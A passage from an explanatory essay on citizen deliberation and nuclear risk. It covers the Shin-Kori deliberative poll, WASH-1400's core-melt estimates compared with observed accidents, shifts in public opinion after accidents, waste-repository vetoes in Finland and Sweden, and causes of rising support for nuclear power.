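About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and some of those involved credit the hearings. David Clem, a councillor in 1976 who later became a property developer, told GBH News that companies came because the rules were established. Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, said the same. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) also argues that the ordinance anchored the industry in the city.

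Biogen's internal documents partly support them. One executive preferred Cambridge because the battle there "has been fought", while the surrounding towns were uncertain. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried to set up in neighbouring Somerville, which had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan in early 1981. The aldermen would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on the site. It met more protests in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

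Companies valued predictable rules, but their choice of location doesn't show that the board made residents accept the research. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard. Cambridge was losing manufacturing jobs, and a 1980 state law limited residential property taxes, so the city had a strong reason to want commercial taxpayers. Before the vote on the Genetics Institute's new site, Vellucci privately told its chief executive, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company there. Most scientists had also stopped worrying by then. In California, the industry grew quickly under looser rules.

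Somerville is the best comparison, because its residents had heard the same reassurances from scientists and seen the same years pass without a disaster. But some people in Cambridge were frightened too when Biogen arrived. The clearest difference between the two cities is that Cambridge had a procedure for deciding what a company had to do to get a permit.

### Shin-Kori 5 and 6

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to stop work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were already 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. Moon suspended construction and, after an outcry, promised to let citizens decide. A nine-member committee then ran a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, study and discuss the subject, and answer the survey again.

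The committee surveyed its participants four times. It first telephoned about 20,000 adults, and from those willing to continue it chose 500, balanced by age, sex and opinion of the reactors. It surveyed this group before a three-day forum in October, as the forum opened, and at its close. Between surveys, the participants received a 70-page book and 11 video lectures, and could put questions to experts from both sides. At the forum they alternated between presentations, small groups and questions to the experts. Of the 500, 471 completed the process.

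Undecided participants shifted the most. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that the number with no settled view fell from about 130 at the start of the forum to about 13 at the end, and that opinion moved towards finishing the reactors. In the end, 59.5% favoured completion and 40.5% cancellation. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) gives the count as 275 to 196, or 58.4% for completion, so the organisers presumably weighted the answers to match the population.

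Participants gave safety an average importance of 6.7 out of 7, higher than any other consideration, and 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run, so the result doesn't show that they were confident in nuclear safety. Kim and colleagues also found that the importance people attached to safety, cost and most other considerations hardly changed during the forum. In terms of the earlier sums for the engineer and the neighbour, many participants changed their verdicts while their weights stayed about the same. They may have lowered their estimate of the chance of an accident, or they may have disliked abandoning reactors that were more than a quarter built, but we can't tell which from the importance ratings.

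Deliberation does not always favour the industry. Matsui (2020) compares the Korean poll with one that Japan's government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima nuclear accident. In the Japanese poll, support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The accident was still recent, and the participants were also considering a different question, the country's energy mix for 2030.

### Choosing and briefing the panel

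The fairness of a hand-picked board depends on the person who picks it. Random selection removes most of that discretion, but organisers cannot force people to take part, and no more than about 30% of those telephoned in Korea were willing to continue. Balancing the panel by opinion stops one side from packing it, as can happen at open meetings like those of the 2003 British debate on genetically modified crops, but it does not make volunteers typical in other ways. For example, people willing to give up a month of evenings and a weekend may be unusually ready to change their minds.

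A national sample also gives very few places to the people who live beside the plant. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the Shin-Kori process for neglecting them. A later Korean panel on expanding a storage facility at the Wolseong nuclear plant used 145 residents of Gyeongju, the host city, instead of a national sample. Asia Economy's *Review Committee* reports that 81.4% of them approved the expansion, but anti-nuclear groups called the result invalid because the organisers had excluded neighbouring Ulsan.

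The Korean committee took care over the briefing. Each side wrote its own chapter of the book, and half the copies printed the chapters in reverse order. Nuclear experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. Kim and Yim nevertheless found signs that the last speaker had an outsized influence, although her side lost the vote. In the final survey, many participants wrote that the government should protect or compensate local residents, a subject that had taken up about five seconds of the video lectures. The speaker, an opponent of the reactors, had raised it in a presentation just before they answered. Kim and Yim attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one heard last. She may also have made a good point that the earlier material had left out.

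Participants complained most about the lack of time to talk. The forum had four 60-minute sessions in groups of nine or ten, which allowed an average of roughly 25 minutes of speech per person over the weekend. The Cambridge board deliberated for 25 hours, or nearly three hours for each of its nine original members. Organisers have to trade statistical representativeness against the chance to question witnesses, because nine people are too few to represent a city and 471 are too many to question every witness.

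*The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) found that participants who considered the Korean process fair were more likely to change their opinions. Seeing the process as fair may have made them more open to the other side's arguments. It's also possible that changing their minds led people to judge the process more favorably.

### From the panel to everyone else

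Both panels were advisory. The Cambridge council turned its board's advice into law. In South Korea, Moon had promised beforehand to respect the panel's vote, as Aju Daily noted, and breaking that promise would have been embarrassing. He restarted construction and, citing the panel's wish for less nuclear power, said the government would allow no new reactors. Both places also kept some citizen oversight. The Cambridge committee still exists, and the company building the Korean reactors set up a citizen monitoring group in 2018.

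Panel members have heard evidence that their neighbours have not, so their neighbours may not come to agree with them. James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, recommended in *Why deliberative polling?* that organisers also interview a control group from the original 20,000 at the time of the forum. Comparing this group with the participants would show how much of the change in participants' views came from deliberation and how much from the news, which mattered in Korea because national television was broadcasting debates on the same subject. The committee's four surveys do not seem to have included such a group.

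The limited evidence on the wider public is mixed. Participedia cites a 2018 study of students at Seoul National University that found anti-nuclear feeling rose after the decision. In January 2026, however, Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* reported that 90% of South Koreans considered nuclear plants necessary and 70% wanted planned new ones to go ahead. Because more than eight years had passed and the government was planning two more reactors, the poll is very weak evidence of how the 471 participants in 2017 influenced public opinion.

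## How nuclear accidents tested the experts' estimates

The South Korean participants could question experts about the risk of a reactor accident but couldn't check the answers themselves. The accidents since 1979 provide a partial check, because American experts had published a figure for that risk beforehand.

Nuclear experts took a long time to produce an estimate of how likely a major accident was. In 1957 an official study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, and opponents of nuclear power quoted it for years. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission tried to respond by calculating the probability of such an accident. One estimate in the 1960s, based on very little operating data, could not rule out one major accident for every 500 years that a reactor ran. By another method, a reactor running since the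 age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The Commission published neither. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when it should at less than one in 400 trillion, which Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Commission, called "nonsense".

In 1972 the Commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to lead a proper attempt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the older agency's regulatory work, published his team's report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

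### From a broken pipe to a melted core

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If nothing cools it, the core melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity. Nobody had seen this happen in a large commercial plant, so Rasmussen's team broke the accident into smaller failures that engineers had seen.

An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces the possible causes back to parts such as pumps and valves, which have failure records.

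Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The core then melts if the plant has no electricity or the emergency cooling fails. The fault tree for electricity has two branches because the safety systems need alternating current for their pumps and direct current for their controls. In the study's example, each supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so the chance of losing at least one is about 2 in 1,000.

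The alternating current can come from the public grid or from the plant's diesel generators, and it fails only if both do. If the grid fails one time in 20 and the diesels one time in 50, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 1,000. Suppose also that the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. Then:

P(melt from a broken pipe) = P(break) × [P(no electricity) + P(electricity) × P(cooling fails)]

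= 1/10,000 × [0.002 + (0.998 × 0.01)] ≈ 1.2 in a million per year

Rasmussen's team examined thousands of accident sequences and added up the probabilities of the important ones. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the 100 reactors they expected to be operating in the United States by about 1980. They also thought most melts would do little harm outside the plant, and that only about 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people soon afterwards.

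The weak point in this estimate is multiplying the failure probabilities of the grid and the diesels. If whatever cuts off the grid also disables the diesels half the time, both fail one time in 40, which is 25 times as often as the multiplication gives. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The team searched hard for such failures but judged that large waves at coastal plants posed "negligible risks".

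### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven specialists under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had been pessimistic in giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, but optimistic in other assumptions, particularly about failures with a common cause. The reviewers were certain only that it had understated its uncertainty. They also complained that its executive summary, the part most politicians and members of the public read, did not show the full consequences of an accident.

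On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, though it continued to support the method.

Some industry specialists thought the reviewers had been too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bars were much too narrow. Even after Three Mile Island, the paper *WASH-1400* (1981) concluded from operating experience that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate.

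Three Mile Island's second reactor partly melted on 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and human error as important causes of a melt, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for paying these causes too little attention. The NRC's historian wrote in a 2011 blog post, *The Reactor Safety Study*, that the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". Rasmussen's study had been much more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving reactors safe.

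### Counting the core melts

By 2011 the world's civilian reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, according to Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of melts is about 0.7 (14,500 ÷ 20,000). Five reactors had core melts in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

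The number of accidents depends on what counts as one. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, adds three lesser meltdowns, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any core damage and counts Fukushima as one accident.

| How the melts are counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
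|---|---|---|---|
| Major accidents, Fukushima counted once | 3 | 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Reactors in those accidents | 5 | 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Raju's list of reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Visualizing Energy's list of events | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

The observed rate is therefore roughly four to ten times the estimate. If the estimate had been right and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more by 2011 would have been about 4%. The chance of five independent core melts would have been about 1 in 1,100, but the three at Fukushima had the same cause, so they weren't independent.

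The error margin on the study's graphs covered accident probabilities up to five times its estimates. If the same margin applies to core melts, the worst case was one melt in 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is consistent with the three major accidents but not with the longer lists. Lewis and colleagues seem to have been right that the margin was too narrow.

This comparison is limited because Rasmussen's team studied only two American designs, one pressurised-water reactor and one boiling-water reactor, and never claimed that its estimate applied worldwide. Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor with a very different design. American reactors had operated for roughly 3,600 reactor-years by 2011, with one core melt. The estimate implies about a 16% chance of at least one in that time, so the American record alone does not refute it.

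Fukushima is harder to exclude. The Congressional Research Service's *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* notes that the damaged reactors were a General Electric design also used in the United States. The earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami flooded the diesel generators, so the accident was a common-cause failure like the one in the example above. Raju notes that the site had 13 backup generators and lost all but one. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 would be about 1 in 100 billion.

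Researchers also disagree about whether accidents are becoming rarer. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that operators had learned from earlier accidents. But *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which examined 174 accidents and incidents of all sizes, found that costly ones had become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s. Both could be right, because there have been too few core melts for anyone to detect a modest improvement.

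### How many people the accidents harmed

The NRC estimates that about two million people around Three Mile Island received an average of 1 millirem of radiation from the accident, roughly a sixth of a chest X-ray. The Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry into the accident, thought the main health effect was mental stress. In 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues disputed the official doses after finding more lung cancer and leukaemia where the radioactive plumes had probably passed. An earlier team at Columbia University had studied the same data and had not found convincing evidence that radiation was responsible.

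Chernobyl was far worse. The explosion killed two people, and radiation poisoning killed 28 more within three months, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account. Estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected countries, expected up to 4,000 among the most heavily exposed people. The World Health Organization later added about 5,000 in less contaminated areas. A 2006 report for a Green member of the European Parliament put the total at 30,000 to 60,000, and Greenpeace put it at about 93,000.

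Much of this disagreement is about very small doses to very large numbers of people. Lelieveld and colleagues cite an estimate that the accident gave humanity a combined dose of 930,000 gray. Rasmussen's team assumed about one fatal cancer for every 100 gray of combined dose, which gives 9,300 deaths. The International Commission on Radiological Protection uses a rate of about one for every 20 gray, which gives 46,500, although it warns against using its rate this way. Surveys of cancer cases are unlikely to settle the matter, because a few thousand extra deaths over several decades would be hard to detect among the millions that occur anyway.

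The UN's scientific committee on radiation expects no detectable increase in cancer from the Fukushima accident. In 2014, doctors' groups opposed to nuclear power published a critique of its first report, and some researchers attribute the many thyroid cancers found in local children to radiation. The committee thinks doctors found them because they screened so many children with sensitive equipment. The evacuation itself did serious harm. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) reports at least 573 immediate deaths from it and $166 billion in damage.

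Almost 40% of the laypeople in the 1979 study had expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year for nuclear power. That was far too high for Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but whether it was too high for Chernobyl depends on which estimate of later cancers is right. The number was also not absurd for a worst case, because the Reactor Safety Study predicted that such an accident would cause up to 1,500 cancer deaths a year on top of the 3,300 prompt deaths, or up to 45,000 cancer deaths over 30 years.

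The experts underestimated how often reactor cores would melt, at least worldwide, while many laypeople expected more deaths than most of the accidents caused. The experts also underestimated the financial damage. They thought the costliest accident would do about $14 billion of damage, or around $60 billion in 2011 prices, but Fukushima cost far more. It's harder to say whether laypeople were wrong about the frequency of accidents, because the 1979 study asked them about deaths, not how often a core would melt.

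### Why an accident that killed nobody mattered

An accident's signal value, or how much people learn from it about the chance of similar or worse accidents, can be large even if nobody is hurt. A train crash may kill dozens of people but have little signal value, because everyone already knows that trains crash. Three Mile Island happened after only about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, according to *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*. That paper judged the accident consistent with the estimates in the WASH-1400 study, but the accident was still strong evidence for anyone who had doubted them.

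Suppose someone was 90% confident in a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years and gave a 10% chance to the old figure of one per 500. The probability of at least one melt in 400 reactor-years is 2% at the first rate and 55% at the second, about 28 times as high. After a melt in that period, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the old figure from 10% to about 76%. A person could therefore become much more worried after Three Mile Island without exaggerating anything or misunderstanding the radiation doses.

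Signal value explains why one person might change their mind. In their 1988 paper on the social amplification of risk, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain how such reactions spread and grow. They argued that news of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, officials, journalists and friends, who select and interpret it. People then respond to the version they receive, and their responses have further effects. The process can also weaken a signal, which they call attenuation.

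Early information about the Three Mile Island accident was confused. On the third day, NRC officials in Washington mistook a radiation reading taken above the plant's chimney for one at ground level, and recommended an evacuation. The governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, officials feared that hydrogen inside the reactor might explode, and journalists reported this before other experts showed that it could not.

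The way people interpreted the news made it more alarming. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier, so many Americans already knew a story that fitted the confusion. The contradictory statements also suggested that nobody was in control, which is one of the things that make people dread a hazard.

People then acted on what they had heard. A survey for the NRC found that about 144,000 people left the area, many times the number the governor had advised to go. The consequences spread to the plant's owner, whose undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until 1985, and then to the whole industry, as the NRC imposed costly new requirements on other plants. Utilities also cancelled many planned reactors, but this is weaker evidence of amplification because they had begun cancelling them before the accident, as demand for electricity slowed.

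### Public opinion after each accident

CBS News and *The New York Times* asked Americans several times whether they approved of building more nuclear plants.

| Date | Approved |
|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, after Fukushima | 43% |

Supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one in the Harris poll of October 1978, so much of the fall in support between the first two polls probably came after the Three Mile Island accident. Those two polls were 21 months apart, though, and the accident can't account for every change between them. Support recovered a little within months and then declined again, and opponents were in the majority by the early 1980s, before Chernobyl. Fukushima affected American opinion for a much shorter time. Gallup, using a different question, found 57% in favour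 of nuclear energy just before the accident and 57% a year later.

Countries reacted very differently to Chernobyl. Italians voted in a 1987 referendum, by more than 70% on each of three questions, to repeal laws that helped the nuclear industry, and Italy closed its plants. France, which had received some of the same fallout, went on building reactors.

Within weeks of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the polling network WIN-Gallup International surveyed 47 countries and found that support for nuclear energy had fallen from 57% to 49% overall, from 62% to 39% in Japan, from 83% to 70% in China and from 34% to 26% in Germany. The "before" figures are unreliable because the pollsters asked people to remember what they had thought before the accident, and those who had just turned against nuclear power might misremember their earlier view. The political response was not in proportion to the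 change in opinion. Germany, where most people were already opposed, decided to close all its reactors after support fell by eight points. In Japan, the change in opinion lasted over a decade, and the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* did not find a majority in favour of restarting reactors until 2023.

Insiders seem to have been much less affected. Around 1980, Rothman and Lichter surveyed scientists listed in a standard American directory. Of all those surveyed, 89% wanted nuclear power development to proceed, as did 95% of those in energy-related fields and every specialist in nuclear energy or radiation. The shares who would accept a plant in their own city were 69%, 80% and 98%, respectively. These results show a wide gap between specialists and the public soon after Three Mile Island, but not whether the accident had changed the specialists' minds, because nobody had surveyed the same scientists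 beforehand. The survey also measured acceptance more than perceived risk.

### Can social amplification be wrong?

Critics object that social amplification can explain any outcome once it is known, because alarm counts as society amplifying the risk and a lack of alarm counts as society attenuating it. They also question the baseline for measuring amplification. If it is the experts' estimate, people who reacted strongly to Three Mile Island count as exaggerating, even though the experts' estimate of core melts may have been several times too low.

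The objection is fair, and supporters often describe the idea as a framework for organising research rather than a theory. Some have looked for regular patterns. In 1992, Ortwin Renn and colleagues compared 128 hazardous events and found that the number of people exposed explained the public's response better than the number of deaths or injuries. This is a step towards a theory, but they chose and analysed the events after the public had reacted.

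Researchers would have to commit to a prediction before they knew how people would react to test the idea properly. They could measure in advance how familiar a technology is and how much people trust its managers, then use the first days of news coverage to predict how far opinion will move and for how long. If opinion moved as much after events with a low predicted signal value as after events with a high one, the theory would be wrong.

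Past accidents show how hard it would be to develop a testable theory of public reaction. The 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain released at least 1,000 times as much radioactive iodine as Three Mile Island, according to figures collected by Lelieveld and colleagues, yet it did not turn the British public against nuclear power. The second Saint-Laurent meltdown came in March 1980, only a year after Three Mile Island, when reporters should have been looking for another accident, yet few people outside France have heard of it. Reasons are easy to suggest in hindsight, such as secrecy about Windscale and the small amount of fuel that melted at Saint-Laurent. To make a theory testable, researchers would have to state beforehand how much each of these reasons counts.

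## What has narrowed the gap over nuclear power

Fifteen years after Fukushima, American support for nuclear power is about as high as at any time since the early 1990s, and support has also grown in Sweden and France. Gallup, in *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, and Pew Research Center, in *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), ask Americans different questions, and Gallup (2026) also asks about a plant in the respondent's own area. *Gör Sverige kärnkraftsstort igen* (Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand, 2026) covers forty years of University of Gothenburg surveys. The French nuclear safety authority, ASNR (2025), publishes a yearly barometer of perceived risks. The table shows the percentage in favour.

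| Country and question | Earlier | In between | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, use nuclear energy | 57% (1994) | 62% (2010) | 61% (2025) |
| United States, build more plants | 43% (2020) | 57% (2023) | 59% (2025) |
| United States, build a plant in your area | 34% (2001) | 40% (2007) | 45% (2026) |
| Sweden, use it in the long term | 12% (1986) | 31% (2020) | 49% (2025) |
| France, build new plants | 44% (2021) | 50% (2022) | 48% (2024) |

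Support has risen unevenly. A majority of Americans opposed nuclear energy in 2016, so the change since then is dramatic, but the rise since 1994 is four points. Swedish support fell to 26% in 2017 and then doubled in five years.

The level of support a survey finds also depends on how it words the options. Analysgruppen's *Stable support for Swedish nuclear power* (2026), from a network of energy-industry and university experts, reports that only 5% of Swedes want politicians to close the plants, whereas Holmberg and colleagues count 30% who want to phase them out. The two results are compatible. In the Analysgruppen poll, 29% would keep today's reactors but build no more, which sounds like support. The university's survey includes a similar option, to phase out nuclear power but run the reactors until they wear out, which Holmberg and colleagues count as opposition. A quarter of Swedes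 chose it in 2024, according to *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Sweden 2024* (Axelsson, Holmberg and Stenman, 2025).

In 2014, Pew found that 65% of AAAS members favoured building more nuclear plants, compared with 45% of the public. Public support was 59% in 2025, so if the scientists' opinion has not changed, the gap has narrowed from 20 points to 6. But nobody seems to have asked the scientists again, and their support had already fallen from 70% in 2009. The question also measures acceptance, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that people fear nuclear power less.

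### Inquiry and inspection

Three Mile Island led to an overhaul of the American industry. The mathematician John Kemeny chaired President Carter's twelve-member inquiry, which included a woman who lived near the plant. In October 1979 it reported that the main problem was people rather than equipment. Operators were poorly trained, and both the utilities and the NRC had come to assume that the plants were safe enough. Eighteen months before the accident, a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but nobody had passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

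The Kemeny Commission recommended improving training and control rooms, building new plants away from cities, and licensing plants only after their emergency plans had been approved. It also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more power. The commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year.

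INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who watch the operators at work, compare what they see with best practice elsewhere, and help grade the plant from 1 to 5. The public never sees the grades, but INPO presents them to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. A low grade also raises the plant's insurance premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one company's plant could ruin all of them.

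Pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, can work slowly. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

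INPO probably made American plants safer, but it is a poor explanation for the change in public opinion. Few people have heard of it, and the grades it gives plants are secret. Americans turned further against nuclear power in INPO's first years, and the latest rise in support came four decades later. INPO may have helped indirectly by preventing another core melt in the United States, since one would surely have reduced support.

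### Can trust recover?

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He gave 103 university students 45 imaginary news items about the management of a large nuclear plant in their community. They rated how strongly each would raise or lower their trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, had much more effect than good news, such as a year without reported problems. The only good news that strongly affected many students was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had received the legal power to shut the plant.

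However, the bad news was more informative than the good news. Suppose honest managers have a quiet year 95% of the time and dishonest ones 85% of the time. Suppose also that 0.5% of honest managers and 10% of dishonest ones are caught in a cover-up in any year. By Bayes' rule, a quiet year multiplies the odds that the managers are honest by about 1.1, and a cover-up divides them by 20. Even someone with no bias towards bad news would need to see 27 quiet years to make up for one cover-up.

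Later studies also found limits to the asymmetry. In 2004 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon found it in a British survey about genetically modified food, but it depended partly on what people already thought of the technology. Mathew White and Richard Eiser reported in 2005 that it was weaker for general policies than for specific incidents. This is consistent with Slovic's exception, the citizens' board, which was a policy.

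French opinion shows that confidence can return after an accident. In November 2024, 64% agreed that operators take every precaution to keep French plants very safe, the highest figure since the question was first asked in 2007. *Baromètre 2024* (Lutun, Bourgois and Bueso, 2024) reports that trust in the authorities to protect people from nuclear plants rose by 7 points in a year to 42%. But average trust across all the risks in the survey, which covered a shorter list that year, also rose, from 26% to 32%, so much of the increase may have had nothing to do with nuclear power. The rise in trust also came a year after the jump in support for new plants, which is the wrong order if trust caused the support.

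### A veto over the waste

Finland and Sweden gave local people a power like the one that impressed Slovic's students. Spent fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so both countries plan to bury it in copper canisters several hundred metres down in bedrock. Under a Finnish law of 1987, the government cannot approve a site unless the municipal council agrees. Posiva, the waste company, studied four sites and chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. The council voted in favour by 20 to 7 in 2000, and parliament approved the choice of site the next year. Posiva also lent Eurajoki money for a new home for elderly people.

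Swedish municipalities also have a veto, which the government can override only in narrow circumstances. The waste company SKB met protests when it drilled test holes in the 1980s, and in 1992 it asked for municipalities to volunteer instead. Two in the north, Storuman and Malå, took part in early studies but voted no in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both. It then turned to places that already had nuclear plants, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, over Oskarshamn. Östhammar and Oskarshamn had agreed beforehand that whichever was not chosen would receive three-quarters of a development package worth up to 2 billion kronor. Östhammar's council gave its consent in 2020.

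The United States did the reverse. A 1982 law called for comparing several sites, but in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear plants. When Nevada's governor objected in 2002, Congress overrode the objection, which took only a simple majority in both houses. The state fought the project in court until the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. Officials in Nye County, where the mountain is, had wanted the repository, so the county might have approved it under Finland's rules. The result therefore depends on whether the county or the state counts as local.

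A veto makes a settlement more likely because people risk little by listening to a proposal they can refuse. It doesn't necessarily reduce their fear, and the host communities in both countries already lived beside reactors and depended on them for jobs. *Ännu ett energival?* (Rönnerstrand, 2026) reports that 63% of Swedes in 2025 thought their country would be able to store its nuclear waste safely in the long term. In France in 2024, 35% thought safe storage was already possible. The questions differ, but the results are consistent with Sweden's process having reassured people.

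Progress on waste disposal can't explain much of the rise in support, though. Americans and the French both became more favourable without a repository for spent fuel. In Finland, the share with a positive opinion has grown from one in four to over 60% in four decades. A spokeswoman for the plant operator TVO, quoted in European Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Energy Public Support Remains at All-Time High in Finland*, credited the opening of a new reactor and a better understanding of the benefits of steady, large-scale power. She had a commercial reason to say so, but she could equally have credited Finland's repository.

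### Living next door

People who live near nuclear plants usually like them more than other people do. In EDF's *Étude de perception des riverains et frontaliers 2025* (2025), 66% of those living around the Cattenom plant favoured new reactors in France, compared with 48% nationally. EDF runs the plant and commissioned the survey. CLIN Info's *La perception de la sûreté nucléaire à la centrale de Blaye* (2026) summarises a local authority's survey near the Blayais plant, in which 65% had no doubts about the plant's safety, although respondents felt poorly informed about the risks. Only 220 people answered the online survey, and a fifth of them lived outside the emergency-planning zone.

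In the United States, Bisconti has surveyed people living within ten miles of a nuclear plant for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby. In the first survey, in 2005, 83% favoured nuclear energy, even though the survey excluded households with someone who worked for the power company. In Gallup's national poll that year, 35% favoured building a plant in their own area.

Familiarity may reassure people who live near a plant, since twenty years without an incident gives them some evidence that it is safe. But people who fear reactors are less likely to move near one and more likely to leave. Neighbours also get benefits that others don't, and 82% of those around Cattenom thought the plant was good for jobs and the economy. Researchers would have to follow the same residents from before a plant opened, including those who moved away, to separate these explanations.

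Even if living near a nuclear plant reassures people, it can't have caused the national rise in support in the United States. The number of American reactors fell from 111 in 1990 to 94 in 2025, while support grew.

### Prices, parties, climate and age

Energy prices fit the timing better, at least in Europe. Swedish support rose from 31% in 2020 to 54% in 2022, and Rönnerstrand notes that electricity prices were high before that year's election. In Switzerland, gfs.bern's *Étude sur la sécurité d'approvisionnement* (2026) found that 79% wanted to keep the existing plants running, while scepticism about importing more electricity was growing.

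The American evidence is more mixed. Bisconti Research (2026) finds that people who see energy as a more serious problem are more favourable to nuclear power. But in 2022, when 47% of Americans worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy, Gallup found them divided over nuclear energy. By 2025 only 35% worried that much, and support had reached 61%. Perhaps people changed their minds during the price shock and kept their new opinion, or perhaps prices were not the main reason support rose.

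Swedish politics may have mattered as much as prices. The right-wing parties campaigned in 2022 for more nuclear power, and support among people on the right rose from 50% to 78% between 2020 and 2022. Party loyalty can't be the whole explanation, because support also rose on the left, from 19% to 34%. Support didn't depend on constant publicity either. By 2025 the Swedish media mentioned nuclear power less than half as often as in the election year, but support had fallen by only five points.

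Climate policy gives some former opponents of nuclear power a reason to accept it. When Pew asked Americans who favoured more nuclear plants for their main reason, 40% said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon. But support rose by about the same amount among Republicans as among Democrats, and in Sweden people who are interested in the environment remain more hostile to nuclear power than others. In France, *61% of French people consider nuclear energy to be a strategic asset*, a poll by the nuclear fuel company Orano, found that more than half the public thinks nuclear energy contributes to global warming, so those people are unlikely to support it for the sake of the climate.

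Technology companies' demand for nuclear plants to power their data centres became prominent only around 2024, and 14 of the 16 points in Pew's increase came before the end of 2023. Gallup also reports that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, more than the 53% who would oppose a nuclear plant.

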